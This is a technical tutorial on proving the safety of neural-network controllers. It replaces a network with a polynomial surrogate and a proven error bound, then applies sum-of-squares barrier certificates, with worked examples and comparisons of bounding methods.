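# Replacing a neural controller with a polynomial and an error bound in sum-of-squares safety proofs

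## Neural controllers, barrier certificates and sums of squares

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It repeatedly takes in the system's current state (for a drone, perhaps position, velocity and tilt) and outputs a control input such as motor thrust. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to increase a numerical reward collected in simulated runs. Simulation can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting states, so a controller that does well in simulation may still crash from an untried one. Safety verification aims to prove mathematically that the system stays safe from every possible starting state.

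Since the early 2000s, control theorists have had an algebraic way to find safety proofs for systems whose equations of motion are polynomials. They search for a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the dangerous ones, and use sums of squares to check the inequalities it must satisfy. A neural network is not a polynomial, so the method does not apply to it directly. One workaround is to replace the network with a polynomial, prove a bound on the difference between the two, and prove safety for every controller within that bound of the polynomial.

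### The closed loop

The state x is a list of numbers. Hall (2019), in *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials*, describes it as enough information to predict the system's future if nothing from outside interferes. The physical system, or plant, follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the state's rate of change and u is the control input. The controller is a function u = k(x). Substituting it into the plant equation gives the closed loop, x′ = f(x, k(x)), in which the starting state alone determines the motion.

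A safety problem also needs three sets of states: a starting set, an unsafe set, and a domain in which the analysis holds. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each set by polynomial inequalities. For instance, a disc of radius r around the origin is the set where r² − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state while it remains in the domain. The guarantee does not cover trajectories that leave the domain.

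The smallest interesting case has one state and one neuron. Take the plant x′ = x + u. With no control the state grows exponentially, and a start at 0.5 passes 1.2 after about 0.88 units of time. Now let the controller be u = −2 tanh(x), where tanh is the S-shaped function, common in neural networks, that rises from −1 to 1. The sets are:

- starting states: |x| ≤ 0.5, or 0.25 − x² ≥ 0
- unsafe states: |x| ≥ 1.2, or x² − 1.44 ≥ 0
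- domain: |x| ≤ 1.5, or 2.25 − x² ≥ 0

The closed loop is x′ = x − 2 tanh(x). Near the origin tanh(x) is close to x, so the velocity is roughly −x and the state decays to zero. Far from the origin the neuron saturates. The control never exceeds 2 in size, and beyond |x| ≈ 1.92 the plant's own growth outweighs it. Like many real controllers, this one works only near the origin.

### The barrier theorem

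The direct way to check safety is to follow the system's motion. A simulation does this from a single starting state. Reachability tools enclose every state reachable from a set of starting states, but the computation has to stop at some finite time, and the guarantee holds only up to that time.

Even in two dimensions, following trajectories for a finite time can fail to prove safety. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, considers the system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, with starting states in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0). The disc contains an unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0). Trajectories that start very near it can stay there arbitrarily long before moving away, so no finite horizon covers them all. Prajna used a barrier certificate of degree four to prove that every trajectory from the starting disc avoids a disc around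 (−1, −1), without computing any trajectories.

The theorem behind that proof concerns a differentiable function B of the state. Its Lie derivative, LB, is the rate at which B changes along the motion: the gradient of B times the velocity, or the sum of ∂B/∂xᵢ · fᵢ(x, k(x)) over the coordinates. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, B is a barrier certificate if

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state,
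2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
3. LB(x) > 0 at every state of the domain where B(x) = 0,

and if such a B exists, the closed loop is safe. (Much of the literature, Prajna's thesis included, flips all the signs, so that B is negative on the safe side.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts where B ≥ 0 and later reaches a point where B < 0. Since B varies continuously along the trajectory, there is a last moment before that point at which B equals 0, and B is negative right after it. The rate of change of B at that moment therefore cannot be positive, but Condition 3 requires it to be. *HHLPy* (2022), a paper on a verification tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete steps, proves the rule this way.

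The guarantee has no time limit because the argument doesn't depend on how long the trajectory has been running. The argument also doesn't require solving the differential equation, since the third condition involves only the velocity at states where B = 0, and f and k give that velocity directly. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) likewise states that, for systems with learned parts, the certificate rules out unsafe states in finite or infinite time.

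The inequality in condition 3 must be strict. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) stated the theorem with a non-strict inequality, so B only had to be non-decreasing where it equals 0. An example from Prajna's thesis, which uses the strict version, shows that this is not enough. The system is x′ = 1, with starting states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1. In the present sign convention, B = −x³ is positive on the starting states and negative on the unsafe ones. Its Lie derivative, −3x², equals 0 at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. B therefore satisfies the non-strict conditions, yet the system moves from the starting state −1 to the unsafe state 1.

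For the tanh example, B = 1 − x² is a valid certificate for the true network, without approximating the network. B is at least 0.75 on the starting states and at most −0.44 on the unsafe states. It equals 0 at x = 1 and x = −1. Since tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, the velocity at x = 1 is 1 − 1.523 = −0.523. The gradient of B there is −2, so the Lie derivative is about 1.05, which is positive. At x = −1 the velocity and the gradient both change sign, so the Lie derivative is the same.

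This was easy because B = 0 at only two points and someone had already guessed B. With two or more state variables, B = 0 typically holds on a curve or surface, which no finite list of evaluations can cover, and a computer has to find B.

### Sums of squares

Each of the three conditions requires some function to be non-negative, or positive, on some set. This is hard to check even when the function is a polynomial and the set is the whole space. *A Sum of Squares Characterization of Perfect Graphs* (2021) restates the known result that the polynomial problem is NP-hard for any fixed even degree of four or more, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

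Being a sum of squares (SOS) is a stronger property than being nonnegative, and it is much easier to test. A polynomial is SOS if it equals q₁² + … + qₘ² for some polynomials qᵢ. Squares are never negative, so an SOS polynomial is never negative, and the list of squares is a proof that anyone can check by multiplying out.

Blekherman and Wesner (2021), in *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares*, show how to find the squares for

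p(x) = 1 + x + 3x² − x³ + x⁴.

A Gram matrix of p is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix A with p = zᵀAz, where the vector z = (1, x, x²) contains the monomials up to half the degree of p. Comparing coefficients gives five linear equations for the entries of A: a₁₁ = 1, 2a₁₂ = 1, 2a₁₃ + a₂₂ = 3, 2a₂₃ = −1 and a₃₃ = 1. These equations leave one entry, a₁₃, free because x² arises both as 1 · x² and as x · x.

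The polynomial is SOS exactly when some choice of a₁₃ makes A positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A positive semidefinite matrix splits into a sum of pieces wwᵀ, and each piece contributes one square, (wᵀz)². Here every a₁₃ between −1 and (5 − √5)/4 ≈ 0.69 works. With a₁₃ = 0 the matrix has rows (1, ½, 0), (½, 3, −½) and (0, −½, 1), and

p(x) = (1 + x/2)² + (x² − x/2)² + 2.5x².

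At the lower end, a₁₃ = −1, two squares are enough: p(x) = (1 + x/2 − x²)² + 4.75x².

Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy linear equations is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of linear programming that standard solvers handle efficiently at moderate size. The method is useful for barrier certificates because the linear equations may contain further unknowns, so the solver can choose the coefficients of B along with the Gram matrices that prove its properties. Its main limit is the size of the Gram matrices, which grows with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree four, the vector z has 6 entries with two variables and 91 with twelve, which makes the Gram matrix 91 by 91.

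Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the test can miss true inequalities. Hilbert proved in 1888 that the two properties coincide only for polynomials in one variable, quadratics, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. Motzkin gave the first explicit exception in 1967, the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². It is non-negative by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but it is not a sum of squares.

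### Multipliers

An SOS polynomial is non-negative everywhere, but each barrier condition only has to hold on a particular set. For example, the first condition requires B ≥ 0 only on the starting states, so B = 1 − x² can satisfy it even though B is not SOS, since it is negative at x = 2.

Multipliers close this gap. To prove that a polynomial F is non-negative wherever g ≥ 0, look for an SOS polynomial σ, the multiplier, such that F − σg is also SOS. Where g ≥ 0 this gives F ≥ σg ≥ 0. Where g is negative, F may be negative too. In the running example the constant multiplier σ = 1 settles the first two conditions:

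- starting states: (1 − x²) − 1 · (0.25 − x²) = 0.75
- unsafe states: −(1 − x²) − 1 · (x² − 1.44) = 0.44

Both results are positive constants, so each is a square. The constant in the second line is also the margin that strengthens "at most 0" to "less than 0".

The third condition applies where B = 0. Its multiplier λ can be any polynomial, of either sign, because the product λB vanishes on that set. If g, q and h are the polynomials that describe the starting set, the unsafe set and the domain, the SOS version of the theorem for a polynomial closed loop requires that

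- B − σg,
- −B − κq − ε₂, and
- LB − λB − φh − ε₁

are all SOS, where σ, κ and φ are SOS multipliers and ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive numbers that enforce strictness. Yang and colleagues use this form, with one multiplier per inequality where a set needs several. (The product λB contains two unknown polynomials, so finding B takes more than a single semidefinite program.)

Any B that satisfies these constraints is a genuine certificate, but some certificates may not satisfy them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains*, explain that on bounded sets a theorem of Putinar guarantees suitable multipliers for every strictly positive polynomial, if their degree is allowed to be high enough. Yang and colleagues note that the necessary degree can be exponentially large, so in practice they fix a low one and accept that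 the search may miss a certificate.

When the polynomial touches zero, there may be no SOS proof of any degree. Wu and colleagues give the example (signs flipped here) of B = x on starting states described by x³ ≥ 0. B is non-negative there, but a proof would need x = σ₀ + x³σ₁ with σ₀ and σ₁ SOS. Setting x = 0 gives σ₀(0) = 0, and an SOS polynomial that vanishes at 0 is divisible by x². The right-hand side is then divisible by x², but x is not. If the same set is written as x ≥ 0, a proof exists with σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = 1. A failed search is therefore not evidence that the system is unsafe.

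### Where the network breaks the method

If the controller in the running example were instead linear, u = −1.5x, the closed loop would be x′ = −0.5x, and the Lie derivative of B = 1 − x² would be −2x · (−0.5x) = x². φ would not be needed, and with λ = −1 the third expression would be x² + (1 − x²) = 1 before the small ε₁ is subtracted, which completes the proof.

With the actual neuron the Lie derivative is

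LB(x) = −2x · (x − 2 tanh(x)) = −2x² + 4x tanh(x).

The Gram matrix method compares coefficients of monomials, but 4x tanh(x) cannot be written as a finite sum of them. The function tanh is not a polynomial, because it stays between −1 and 1 while every non-constant polynomial is unbounded. No polynomial equals it on a smaller interval either, because tanh is analytic and the two would then have to agree everywhere. The ReLU function max(0, z), the other common building block of networks, is not a polynomial because it has a kink at 0. Larger networks nest such functions in layers, which takes the Lie derivative even further from a form the solver accepts. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) give the restriction to polynomial systems, along with poor scaling to many dimensions, as one reason researchers turned to certificates that are themselves neural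 networks.

Prajna's thesis already described another way to handle non-polynomial systems in general, which is to approximate the equations of motion by polynomials and "cover" the error with an uncertain term. Yang and colleagues apply this idea to the controller in three steps and leave a polynomial plant as it is.

1. Approximate. Choose a polynomial p, the polynomial surrogate, that is close to the network k on the domain.
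2. Bound the error. Prove that |k(x) − p(x)| ≤ μ at every state of the domain, sampled or not. Yang and colleagues derive the number μ from a limit on how fast the network's output can change.
3. Prove safety for every controller within the bound. Replace the control input by p(x) + e, where the error e may take any value in [−μ, μ] and may change from moment to moment, and find a B that satisfies condition 3 for all of these values.

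In the third step the Lie derivative is a polynomial in x and e, so sums of squares apply again. The error bound is another polynomial inequality, (μ + e)(μ − e) ≥ 0, with its own multiplier. The result also holds for the real network because at each state of the domain the network's output lies in p(x) + [−μ, μ], which is called the polynomial inclusion. Yang and colleagues tried this on Prajna's two-dimensional system with a control input added to the second equation. For the first network they trained, p was a cubic in x₁ and x₂, and μ was 0.05 on the square where both coordinates lie between −3 and 3.

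## Approximating the network and proving the error bound

A polynomial inclusion consists of the surrogate p and its proven error bound μ. It has the same form as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval remainder and has its own rules of arithmetic. A network with several outputs needs one inclusion for each output.

The error bound μ needs a proof, but the choice of polynomial p needs no justification. A poor choice of p makes μ large, and the safety proof will probably fail, but it cannot lead to a false claim of safety. If μ is too small at even one state, the barrier certificate may hold for every controller inside the inclusion while the real network lies outside it.

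### Output ranges and measured errors

An output range is an interval that contains every output of the network on the domain. For the running example, k(x) = −2 tanh(x) with |x| ≤ 1.5, it is about [−1.81, 1.81]. The range does not record which output belongs to which state, so the constant controller u = 1.81 also fits within it. Because that controller drives the state from 0.5 into the unsafe set, no certificate can prove safety from the range alone.

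*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) showed the same effect on a larger network. The ReachNN tool encloses the reachable states of a neural-controlled system one control step at a time. The test system was x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁, with a controller that mixed ReLU and tanh neurons. The aim was to prove that every trajectory from a small box arrives in a goal box. The computed enclosure grew uncontrollably within 25 steps with output ranges, but stayed tight enough to complete the proof with polynomial inclusions.

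A fitted polynomial does keep the dependence on the state, but its error on the samples doesn't bound its error elsewhere. Suppose we fit a straight line through the origin to the network −2 tanh(x) by least squares, using states between −0.5 and 0.5. The line has a slope of about −1.91 and differs from the network by at most 0.03 on those states, but by 1.05 at x = 1.5. Data from simulated trajectories can easily be this concentrated, because a working controller keeps the state near the origin.

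A low average error can hide large errors at some points, even when the samples cover the whole domain. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) checked a network that predicts the next 50 states of a known system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. Their verifier certified an error tolerance of 0.1 on 99.03% of the domain but also found 29 counterexamples.

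### Choosing the polynomial

Both Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use Bernstein polynomials. For one variable on [0, 1] and degree d, the formula is

B(x) = Σ k(c/d) · C(d, c) · xᶜ · (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᶜ, summed over c = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, c) is the binomial coefficient. With n variables, each variable xⱼ has its own degree dⱼ. The sum then runs over all grid points (c₁/d₁, …, cₙ/dₙ), and each network output k(c₁/d₁, …, cₙ/dₙ) gets a product of n such weights, one per variable. A linear change of coordinates carries any other box onto the unit box.

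The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of network outputs. Building B(x) requires evaluating the network but not its derivatives, so the method works for ReLU networks and networks with several kinds of neuron.

Averaging also flattens curves, which makes Bernstein polynomials inaccurate for their degree. We use the running example to compare their error with that of two other ways of choosing p. Least squares minimises the average squared error, here with equal weight on the whole domain. Chebyshev interpolation passes a polynomial through the network's outputs at points that are closer together near the ends of the interval. For a cubic here, these points are ±0.574 and ±1.386.

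| Surrogate for −2 tanh(x) | Polynomial | Largest error for x from −1.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, degree 1 | −1.207x | 0.365 |
| Least squares, degree 1 | −1.442x | 0.353 |
| Near-best line | −1.375x | 0.252 |
| Bernstein, degree 3 | −1.367x + 0.071x³ | 0.276 |
| Least squares, degree 3 | −1.865x + 0.313x³ | about 0.07 |
| Chebyshev interpolation, degree 3 | −1.916x + 0.335x³ | 0.066 |

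The Bernstein cubic is less accurate than a well-chosen straight line. It uses four evaluations of the network, the same number as the Chebyshev cubic, but has four times the error.

The rest of the example uses the line p = −1.375x as the surrogate. Its error k − p is −0.252 at x = −1.5, +0.250 near −0.63, −0.250 near 0.63 and +0.252 at 1.5. These four errors alternate in sign and are all at least 0.249 in size, so by a theorem of de la Vallée Poussin, no polynomial of degree two or less has a largest error below 0.249. Reducing the error noticeably therefore requires at least a cubic.

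As the degree d rises, the Bernstein error shrinks more slowly than the error of the best polynomial. For a Lipschitz function, the general bound on the Bernstein error shrinks like 1/√d. Jackson's theorem, which *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026) also uses, gives a bound for the best polynomial that shrinks like 1/d. For a smooth function such as tanh, the Chebyshev error falls even faster, eventually by a factor of about 2.5 per degree on this domain.

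The size of p also matters, because the sum-of-squares search has to include every term. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each of six variables has 4,096 coefficients and a total degree of 18. Least squares lets the user fix the total degree instead, and a cubic in six variables has only 84 coefficients. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) use least squares to fit p at states sampled along simulated trajectories, and check the error over the whole domain separately.

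A network with L layers is itself a polynomial, of degree n^L, if every neuron applies a Bernstein polynomial of degree n instead of tanh or ReLU. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* proves this by induction over the layers. Such a network needs no error bound in principle. But three layers of degree 4 give degree 64, and in six variables the Gram matrix for a polynomial of that degree has about 2.8 million rows.

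*BernBRS* (2026), a method for analysing the reachable states of these networks, uses the Bernstein coefficients of the neurons' polynomials instead. A polynomial's values on an interval lie between its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients for that interval, and recomputing the coefficients on a smaller interval takes about n² operations. The Bernstein form represents these polynomials exactly, whereas in the surrogate formula above it approximates a function that is not a polynomial.

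### The a priori bound

Bernstein polynomials have the advantage of a proven error formula that needs no further sampling. The formula requires a Lipschitz constant L for the network, a number such that |k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y in the domain.

The formula has a short proof. In one variable, the weight C(d, c)xᶜ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᶜ is the probability of c heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. So B(x) is the expected output of the network at a random point c/d. That point has mean x and standard deviation √(x(1 − x)/d), which is at most 1/(2√d). Since the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the expected output differs from k(x) by at most L/(2√d). With several variables and a box whose longest side is w, the same argument gives

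μ = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ) · w.

The running example has w = 3 and L = 2, since −2 tanh(x) is steepest at the origin, where its slope is −2. For the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial, the formula gives μ = 3, eight times the true error of 0.365. This is looser than the bound of μ = 1.82 that follows from the output range when p = 0. The formula does not fall to 0.27 until degree 124, where the true error is only about 0.01.

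The formula is so loose because it holds for every function with the same L, including jagged ones. Huang and colleagues use it as a rough guide beforehand and a different bound in practice.

### Bounding the network's slope

A single neuron's Lipschitz constant is obvious, but computing the smallest valid L for a deep network is NP-hard in general, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), and even approximating it is infeasible under a standard complexity assumption. In practice, researchers therefore look for a reasonably tight upper bound.

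The simplest Lipschitz bound for the network is a product with one factor per layer. A layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which stretches distances by a factor of at most its norm ‖W‖, and then applies an activation function. Tanh and ReLU have slope at most 1, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has slope at most 1/4. So each layer contributes a factor of ‖W‖, or ‖W‖/4 for sigmoid neurons.

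Huang and colleagues tightened this with a pass through the network. Starting from the box of possible states, their algorithm

1. computes an interval that contains each neuron's input,
2. bounds the neuron's slope on that interval only,
3. multiplies the running value of L by the layer's constant, and
4. computes the interval of outputs, which feeds the next layer.

The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 1.5 has slope at most 0.42. A ReLU neuron whose input never becomes positive has slope 0 and can be ignored.

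The product can still be far too large because it covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, a network with two identical neurons and output tanh(x) − tanh(x) has two weight matrices of norm √2, so the product is 2, but the output is always 0.

Newer methods consider the layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses LipSDP, a semidefinite program that gives tighter bounds than the product of norms. It restricts one matrix in the program to be diagonal because other researchers found counterexamples to an earlier version that allowed a full matrix. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) goes through the network layer by layer to keep the computation small, passing on a matrix that records how the layers interact. It also tightens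 each neuron's slope bound by considering only the inputs that the neuron can receive.

A proof needs an upper bound on L. The 2026 review also covers statistical methods, which estimate L from the slopes between sampled states. None of these slopes can exceed the true constant, so the largest one tends to underestimate L.

### Samples on a grid

With a Lipschitz constant for the network and another for the polynomial, finitely many samples can prove a bound for every state. Let s be the sample nearest to x, at a distance of at most r. Then

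|k(x) − p(x)| ≤ |k(s) − p(s)| + (Lₖ + Lₚ) · r,

because moving from s to x changes the network's output by at most Lₖr and the polynomial's value by at most Lₚr. The largest sampled error plus the margin (Lₖ + Lₚ)r is therefore a valid μ.

The running example uses 301 samples spaced 0.01 apart from −1.5 to 1.5, so every state in that range is within 0.005 of a sample. The Lipschitz constants are 2 for the network and 1.375 for the line, so the margin is (2 + 1.375) × 0.005 ≈ 0.017. The largest sampled error is 0.2522, at the two ends. Adding the margin gives less than 0.27, so μ = 0.27 is a valid error bound.

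This method accepts any polynomial, including one from least squares, and its bound converges to the true error as the grid gets finer. But adding the two constants does not account for cancellation between the network and the polynomial. Here the network and the line both slope downwards, and their difference never changes faster than about 1.02 per unit, so the true margin is less than a third of the proven one.

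Huang and colleagues divide the box into cells, sample the centre of each, and use the network's Lipschitz constant L for the polynomial as well. They cite a result that a Bernstein polynomial is never steeper than the function it approximates. This is correct in one variable but can fail in two when distances are Euclidean. For example, √(x₁² + x₂²) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable on the unit square is x₁ + x₂ − (2 − √2)x₁x₂, whose gradient at the origin is (1, 1), with length √2. A simple fix is to bound the polynomial's slope separately, as Zeng and colleagues do with local constants for each cell.

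The number of cells is a harder problem. To keep the margin below δ in m dimensions, Huang and colleagues need L · w · √m / δ cells, rounded up, along each side of length w. With L = 2, w = 6 and δ = 0.01, two dimensions require 1,698 cells per side, or about 3 million in total. Six dimensions require 2,940 per side, or about 6 × 10²⁰ in total, which would take some 20,000 years to check at a billion evaluations per second.

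Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use the same inequality to bound the difference between a network and the controller it imitates, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. When the error at the training points is at most ε₀, a bound of ε holds for every state if each state is within (ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂) of a training point, where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network.

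Two of their conditions are harder to establish than they look in the inequality. First, the original controller may be smooth only within separate regions, so the nearby training point must lie in the same region as the state, and a dense grid alone does not ensure this. Second, they suggest finite differences as one way to bound L₁, but these estimate L₁ from below, so a guarantee that uses the estimate rests on an unproven premise.

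### ReachNN's benchmark

Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN on six systems with two to four state variables, each with four controllers. In each case, they tried to prove that all trajectories from a small starting box end up in a goal box. ReachNN succeeded in 16 of the 24 cases. Five ended in "Unknown", which means the enclosure grew too large to give an answer, and three were labeled "No". Verisig, an older tool for sigmoid and tanh networks, proved two of those three in about 35 seconds each, so "No" does not show that the property is false.

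A small error bound did not ensure success, as three of the systems show:

| System | Controller | Error bound | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³, x₂′ = u | sigmoid | 0.0200 | proved | 280 |
| same | tanh | 0.0194 | unknown | not given |
| x₁′ = −x₁(0.1 + (x₁ + x₂)²), x₂′ = (u + x₁)(0.1 + (x₁ + x₂)²) | ReLU | 0.0205 | proved | 982 |
| same | ReLU and tanh | 0.0230 | unknown | not given |
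| x₁′ = x₁³ − x₂, x₂′ = x₃, x₃′ = u | ReLU | 0.0040 | proved | 5,487 |
| same | tanh | 0.0039 | unknown | 7,051 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to relatively large approximation errors. Error size can't explain all of them, because the tanh controller in the last row has one of the smallest bounds in the benchmark. Verisig also failed on that controller. The effect of an error depends on how strongly the closed loop amplifies it and how close trajectories come to the edge of the goal.

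The error bounds were mostly margin above the sampled differences between network and polynomial. On a box of side 0.2 in the first system, Huang and colleagues sampled differences of around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU controller and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, but the bounds they reported for the three were between 0.009 and 0.020. This margin also made ReachNN slow. It took 128 to 7,842 seconds on the six ReLU controllers, while Sherlock, a tool specialised in ReLU networks, took 3 to 139 seconds.

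These problems are worse when the network is steep. One controller for a pendulum on a cart had a Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and the error bound became useless by the tenth control step. Huang and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on steepness. Its Lipschitz bound was 14.7, and the analysis gave much tighter results. The results apply only to the second network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that one.

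ReachNN also solves an easier approximation problem than the barrier method, which needs a single inclusion for the whole domain. ReachNN computes a new approximation of the controller at each step, on a small box around the states reachable at that step.

### Solvers applied to the difference

The grid method with Lipschitz constants uses only the network's outputs at the grid points and a bound on how fast those outputs can change between points. Other tools use the network's formula to try to prove −μ ≤ k(x) − p(x) ≤ μ directly.

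Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for a state that violates the inequality. If an exhaustive search finds none, the bound holds. The solver dReal can handle nonlinear functions such as tanh, but it slows down quickly as networks grow. Mathiesen and colleagues ran it on ten networks that each approximated a known system and had three layers of 64 neurons. It exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of them.

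Mixed-integer linear programming suits ReLU networks because a binary variable can represent whether each neuron is on or off. When p is linear, this method can find the largest difference between p and the network exactly. A cubic p can be included only by bounding it above and below with linear pieces.

The method that scales best at present uses linear functions to bound nonlinear expressions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that accepts any expression composed of supported operations, including tanh, ReLU, products and powers, so it can handle both μ − (k − p) and μ + (k − p). For a given box of states, the verifier bounds each operation above and below by linear functions and combines these into linear bounds on the whole expression. If the bounds are too weak, it splits the box and repeats the calculation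 on the smaller boxes, processing tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics processor. A run ends in "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out.

The running example shows why this needs fewer pieces than a grid. For positive x, the curve −2 tanh(x) bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line between any two of its points and above each of its tangents. Five boxes of width 0.3 cover the interval from 0 to 1.5.

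- On each box, the line through the curve's endpoints bounds k − p above by a linear function that equals the true error at both ends of the box. Those errors never exceed 0.2522.
- The tangent at the middle of the box lies at most 0.0174 below the curve, so k − p is never below −0.2499 − 0.0174, or about −0.267.

The negative side mirrors the positive side, so ten boxes are enough to prove μ = 0.27, whereas the grid took 301 samples. The gain comes from subtracting p from k before taking the worst case, which lets their slopes cancel.

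Mathiesen and colleagues use a similar scheme for a network that approximates a known function. On each box, they replace the known function with its tangent plane plus a proven remainder, then use the verifier Marabou to compare the result with the network. They split the box if the remainder is too large or if a reported counterexample is an artefact of the linearisation. With the polynomial p as the known function, this scheme performs the check that an inclusion needs.

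Their method certified all ten of the networks on which they tried dReal, including one with seven inputs in 95 seconds. On a water-tank model that dReal could also handle, their method took 0.56 seconds and dReal took 459. Large networks still take a long time. The procedure examined 3.5 million boxes over 89 hours to show that a network with five layers of 128 neurons stays within 0.6 of one with five layers of 1,024.

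### Statistical bounds

Random testing takes much less computation, and the amount does not grow with the dimension. Alsmeier and colleagues describe earlier work on learned controllers that tested the error at random states and applied Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If 10,000 independent random states all show an error of at most μ, the inequality gives 99.9999% confidence that the error exceeds μ on at most 2.6% of the domain.

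This does not establish a polynomial inclusion. The barrier theorem's third condition concerns only the states where B = 0, which usually have zero volume (in the running example they are the points 1 and −1). The error could therefore exceed the bound at those states even if the bound holds on 97.4% or 99.99% of the domain. More samples reduce the fraction of the domain where the bound may fail, but can't bring it to zero. Extending the result to every state requires another fact about the network, such as a Lipschitz constant, and the grid argument then proves the bound without any probability.

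### The source of a published bound

Yang and colleagues present the a priori Bernstein formula as the way to obtain error bounds, such as the bound of 0.05 for their cubic on the square [−3, 3]². They do not report the network's Lipschitz constant or the Bernstein degrees for this example, but the printed cubic is enough to test whether the formula could have produced 0.05.

On the edge x₁ = −3, the cubic rises from 1.772 at x₂ = 2.6 to 2.810 at x₂ = 3, an increase of 1.038. If the network stays within 0.05 of the cubic, its own output must rise by at least 0.938 over that distance of 0.4. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 2.34. With degree 3 in each variable and width 6, the formula gives

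μ = (2.34/2) · √(1/3 + 1/3) · 6 ≈ 5.7,

more than a hundred times the published figure. To reach 0.05, the formula would need a degree of about 39,000 in each variable.

The printed polynomial also lacks terms such as x₁²x₂², which a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each variable would normally contain. The paper's software may have dropped the higher-degree terms or fitted the cubic in some other way. In either case, the standard formula would not apply directly to the printed polynomial.

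The bound of 0.05 could still be correct, since the formula overestimated the error eightfold even for a single neuron. If the network's Lipschitz constant is not far above 2.34, a grid of several million cells could prove a bound of this size, and a network verifier might too. But the paper does not document either check. To rely on the resulting safety proof, a reader would need the network's weights and a new proof of μ.

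## Taylor models carried through the network

Taylor models compute the polynomial and its error bound together, whereas the methods above choose the polynomial first and bound its error afterwards. The calculation starts with the state itself and updates a polynomial and an error interval at each layer of the network. The pair from the last layer is a polynomial inclusion.

### The arithmetic

A Taylor model of a function f on a domain D consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. The degree of p cannot exceed a chosen order. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that p need not be a Taylor polynomial, despite the name.

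A proof that uses the Taylor polynomial applies to f only if it accounts for the remainder. *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (2026) omits the remainder when it replaces a plant containing trigonometric functions with its third-order Taylor polynomial before an SOS proof, so its theorem covers only the polynomial system.

Let (p, I) and (q, J) be Taylor models of f and g on the same domain, and let R(p) be an interval that contains all values of p on that domain.

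- **Sum.** A Taylor model of f + g is (p + q, I + J).
- **Product.** Multiply p by q and remove the terms above the chosen order, which together form a polynomial r. The remainder is R(p)·J + R(q)·I + I·J + R(r).
- **Composition.** For σ(f), find a Taylor model of σ that is valid for every value in p + I. Substitute p + I into its polynomial by the first two rules, then add its remainder.

An early draft of *POLAR*, a tool for analysing neural-controlled systems, applies the first two rules to 1 − 0.5x² with remainder ±0.1 and x + 0.1x⁴ with remainder ±0.2, for x between −1 and 1. The sum is 1 + x − 0.5x² + 0.1x⁴ with remainder ±0.3. At order 4, the product is x − 0.5x³ + 0.1x⁴ (the draft misprints this polynomial), and its remainder has four parts:

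- The first polynomial is at most 1 in size, which contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.
- The second is at most 1.1 in size, which contributes 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11.
- The two remainders multiply to 0.02.
- The removed term, −0.05x⁶, is at most 0.05 in size.

The total remainder is ±0.38. Most of it comes from multiplying one factor's error by the size of the other factor, so a larger domain produces larger remainders.

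### One layer at a time

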